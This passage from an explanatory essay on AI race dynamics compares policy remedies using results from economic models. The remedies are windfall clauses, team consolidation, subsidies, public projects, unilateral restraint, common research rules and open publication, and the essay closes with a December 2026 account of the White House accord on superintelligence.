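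It does so by lowering enmity, since a firm that would have had to give away much of its winnings loses less when somebody else wins. Let τ be the share pledged and let g measure how bad it is for a firm that the money goes to good causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Firms then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

Suppose five firms with µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5 know one another's capabilities. Without a clause, the risk is 26.5 percent. If they pledge half their winnings and g is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to 15.8 percent. If they pledge everything, enmity disappears and the winner takes full precautions.

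Even a full pledge can benefit these firms. Each expects a payoff of only 0.44 from racing without a clause, on a scale where its own safe success is worth 1. With a full pledge each would get 1 − g, so they gain whenever g is below 0.56. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. They also find that firms that have joined would rarely want to leave after learning one another's capabilities, although the leader would often want a weaker pledge.

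The clause in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would block it. The winner might also break its promise, and a firm with the most powerful technology in the world could be hard to sue. The model is least convincing when the rivals are states, because a share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that fears being dominated by another country, and its enmity might hardly change.

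### Fewer teams and better-funded ones

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitments and a cautious public entrant can each improve welfare in some environments. The same policy can help or hurt depending on the market. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a good policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Supporting firms before reducing their number could raise the risk.

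In the total-effort model, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 7.0 to 4.5 percent, a smaller reduction than the tax of 1 achieves with all five teams still competing. Merging could also raise the risk where the least cautious team sets it for everyone, since the risk in Polborn's solo model is highest with two rivals.

A government can also subsidise a single firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided that a disaster harms the firms beyond losing them the prize. The subsidised firm gets so far ahead that its rivals practically can't compete, and it can then spend its cheap computing power on safety. But a small subsidy can raise the risk, because the favoured firm still has to race and its rivals cut back on safety to keep up.

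Choosing which firm to subsidise is also difficult. Where more capable systems are moderately harder to make safe, a subsidy does the most good when given to the firm that is better at improving performance. Where they are much harder to make safe, it is better to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the more careful firm works reliably only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the firms disagree greatly about how hard safety is. If the careful firm is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise its reckless rival, which is then under less pressure to cut corners. These results are again numerical, and they assume that firms care about performance only as a way to win.

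A cautious public project raises a similar problem because it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful. The author's fixed-budget example is less encouraging. In it, a public project with a speed share of 10 percent joins two private firms and has the same budget as each of them. The private firms raise their speed shares from 33 to 36 percent, and the risk falls only from 33.3 to 32.8 percent. If the public project replaces one of three private firms, the risk falls from 40 to 33 percent. Most of the benefit in that case comes from removing a private firm.

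### The danger of a single winner

The main objection to having fewer teams is that it concentrates power. A company or government that controlled the only advanced AI could escape the checks that rivals, voters and courts normally provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control.

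Having fewer competitors also reduces the benefits of competition, such as lower prices and wider choice. The same paper argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, though not for rare and catastrophic ones. Merging teams to prevent a catastrophe might therefore cause more ordinary accidents. Companies can also use safety as an excuse to limit competition. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

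One reply is that a race with many competitors may still have only one winner. If being first gives lasting control, a race among five companies ends with one dominant company, as a race between two does, but with a higher chance of disaster along the way. This reply fails if a larger field would leave several companies close together at the end, and nobody knows whether it would.

In the total-effort model, merging five teams into two lowers the social cost from 777 to 491, a reduction of 286. As a rough estimate, suppose an abuse of concentrated power would do outsiders 5,000 units of harm, half as much as a catastrophe. The merger would then do more harm than good if it raised the probability of such an abuse by more than about 5.7 percentage points. The threshold would be even lower for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction.

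Merged teams could have widely shared ownership and strong outside oversight, but the people in charge might later remove both. The better reply is that a government can reduce risk without reducing the number of teams. Taxes and common rules leave every team in place, and sharing the winner's gains directly limits how much one company gets. But these policies need an authority strong enough to enforce them, so some of the worry remains.

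### One lab's promise and a rule for everyone

A firm might slow down on its own if it expected its rivals to follow. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. The same happens in the fixed-budget example, but the effect is small. If one of two firms can commit to a speed share before the other chooses, its best choice is 28 percent instead of 33 percent. Its rival then chooses 32 percent, both firms expect to earn more, and the risk falls from 33 to 30 percent. A commitment to 20 percent would lower the risk to 25 percent, but the firm that made it would earn less than it would without committing.

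Gan compares restraint by one lab with several other policies in the main scenario, where the policies change the risk but not total spending.

| Policy | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
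| Every lab publishes all capability findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The lab that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would. With that lab almost out of the contest, each of the other two labs' chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half. At those odds, another month's lead is worth about 10 percent less, so they slow down somewhat. But if the prize were less than three times what each lab is worth without it, a lab that slowed down slightly would cause its rivals to speed up.

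Requiring safety research also cuts the risk less than it should. When the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, labs feel safe enough to raise their research share to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent. The racing labs have no computing power left for customers, which no real company could accept. Labs that needed to earn money could not raise their research share as much, so the model probably understates how far a required safety share could cut the risk.

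The rule that delays arrival by at most a year may be the most useful comparison. It lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, more than either near-total restraint by one lab or the required safety share. It also requires far less of the labs than the rule with no limit on delay. But the risk is still 47 percent, and any common rule needs monitoring, because a lab that cheated secretly would gain a lead over the labs that complied.

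### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, open publication works as well as a common rule, without anybody having to impose limits on research. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all the labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research makes every lab arrive sooner, itself included, and raises the danger for all of them in the same proportion, so it has the same reasons to slow down as the group does.

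Real releases fall well short of this. A company that delays publication keeps a head start, and with Gan's numbers a six-month lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Companies may also keep their best findings private, which restores the reason to race. Foreign rivals can read whatever a company publishes without publishing anything in return.

Open releases can also add rivals, because a team that couldn't have reached the frontier alone can start from published work and then continue in secret. In Gan's main scenario, a fourth separate lab raises the risk to 81 percent. Gan also counts the danger of the shared frontier only once, but a release could give the same dangerous system to many people who take different precautions. A partial move towards openness may therefore raise the risk even though complete openness would lower it.

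### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main joint commitment so far. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is a single page and entirely voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the results. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

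The companies have since agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones limits how fast a company may develop its models.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Its audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety research or do it better, but labs would offset part of that gain by racing faster. If safety knowledge grew a quarter faster, for example, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their original research share, but only to 66 percent once they sped up in response. Gan's model can't show whether the audits will work, and good ones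 might catch dangerous behaviour that isn't in the model.

The signatories could use their regular meetings to negotiate a common pace, but competition law complicates this. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are judged by weighing benefits against harms. An agreement on safety standards or research speed is easier to defend under that test than one on prices or output, though Gan doesn't claim it would be legal.

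The other remedies have made less progress. No government appears to have taxed frontier research, limited research shares or required a windfall clause. Anthropic has shown restraint by delaying its next model, but the delay is short and binds no other lab. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is advancing something like the cautious public project, although a public model would affect the race only if it could compete for the lead. According to Baker Botts, a US government task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Crowell & Moring says the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at about the beginning of February 2027.
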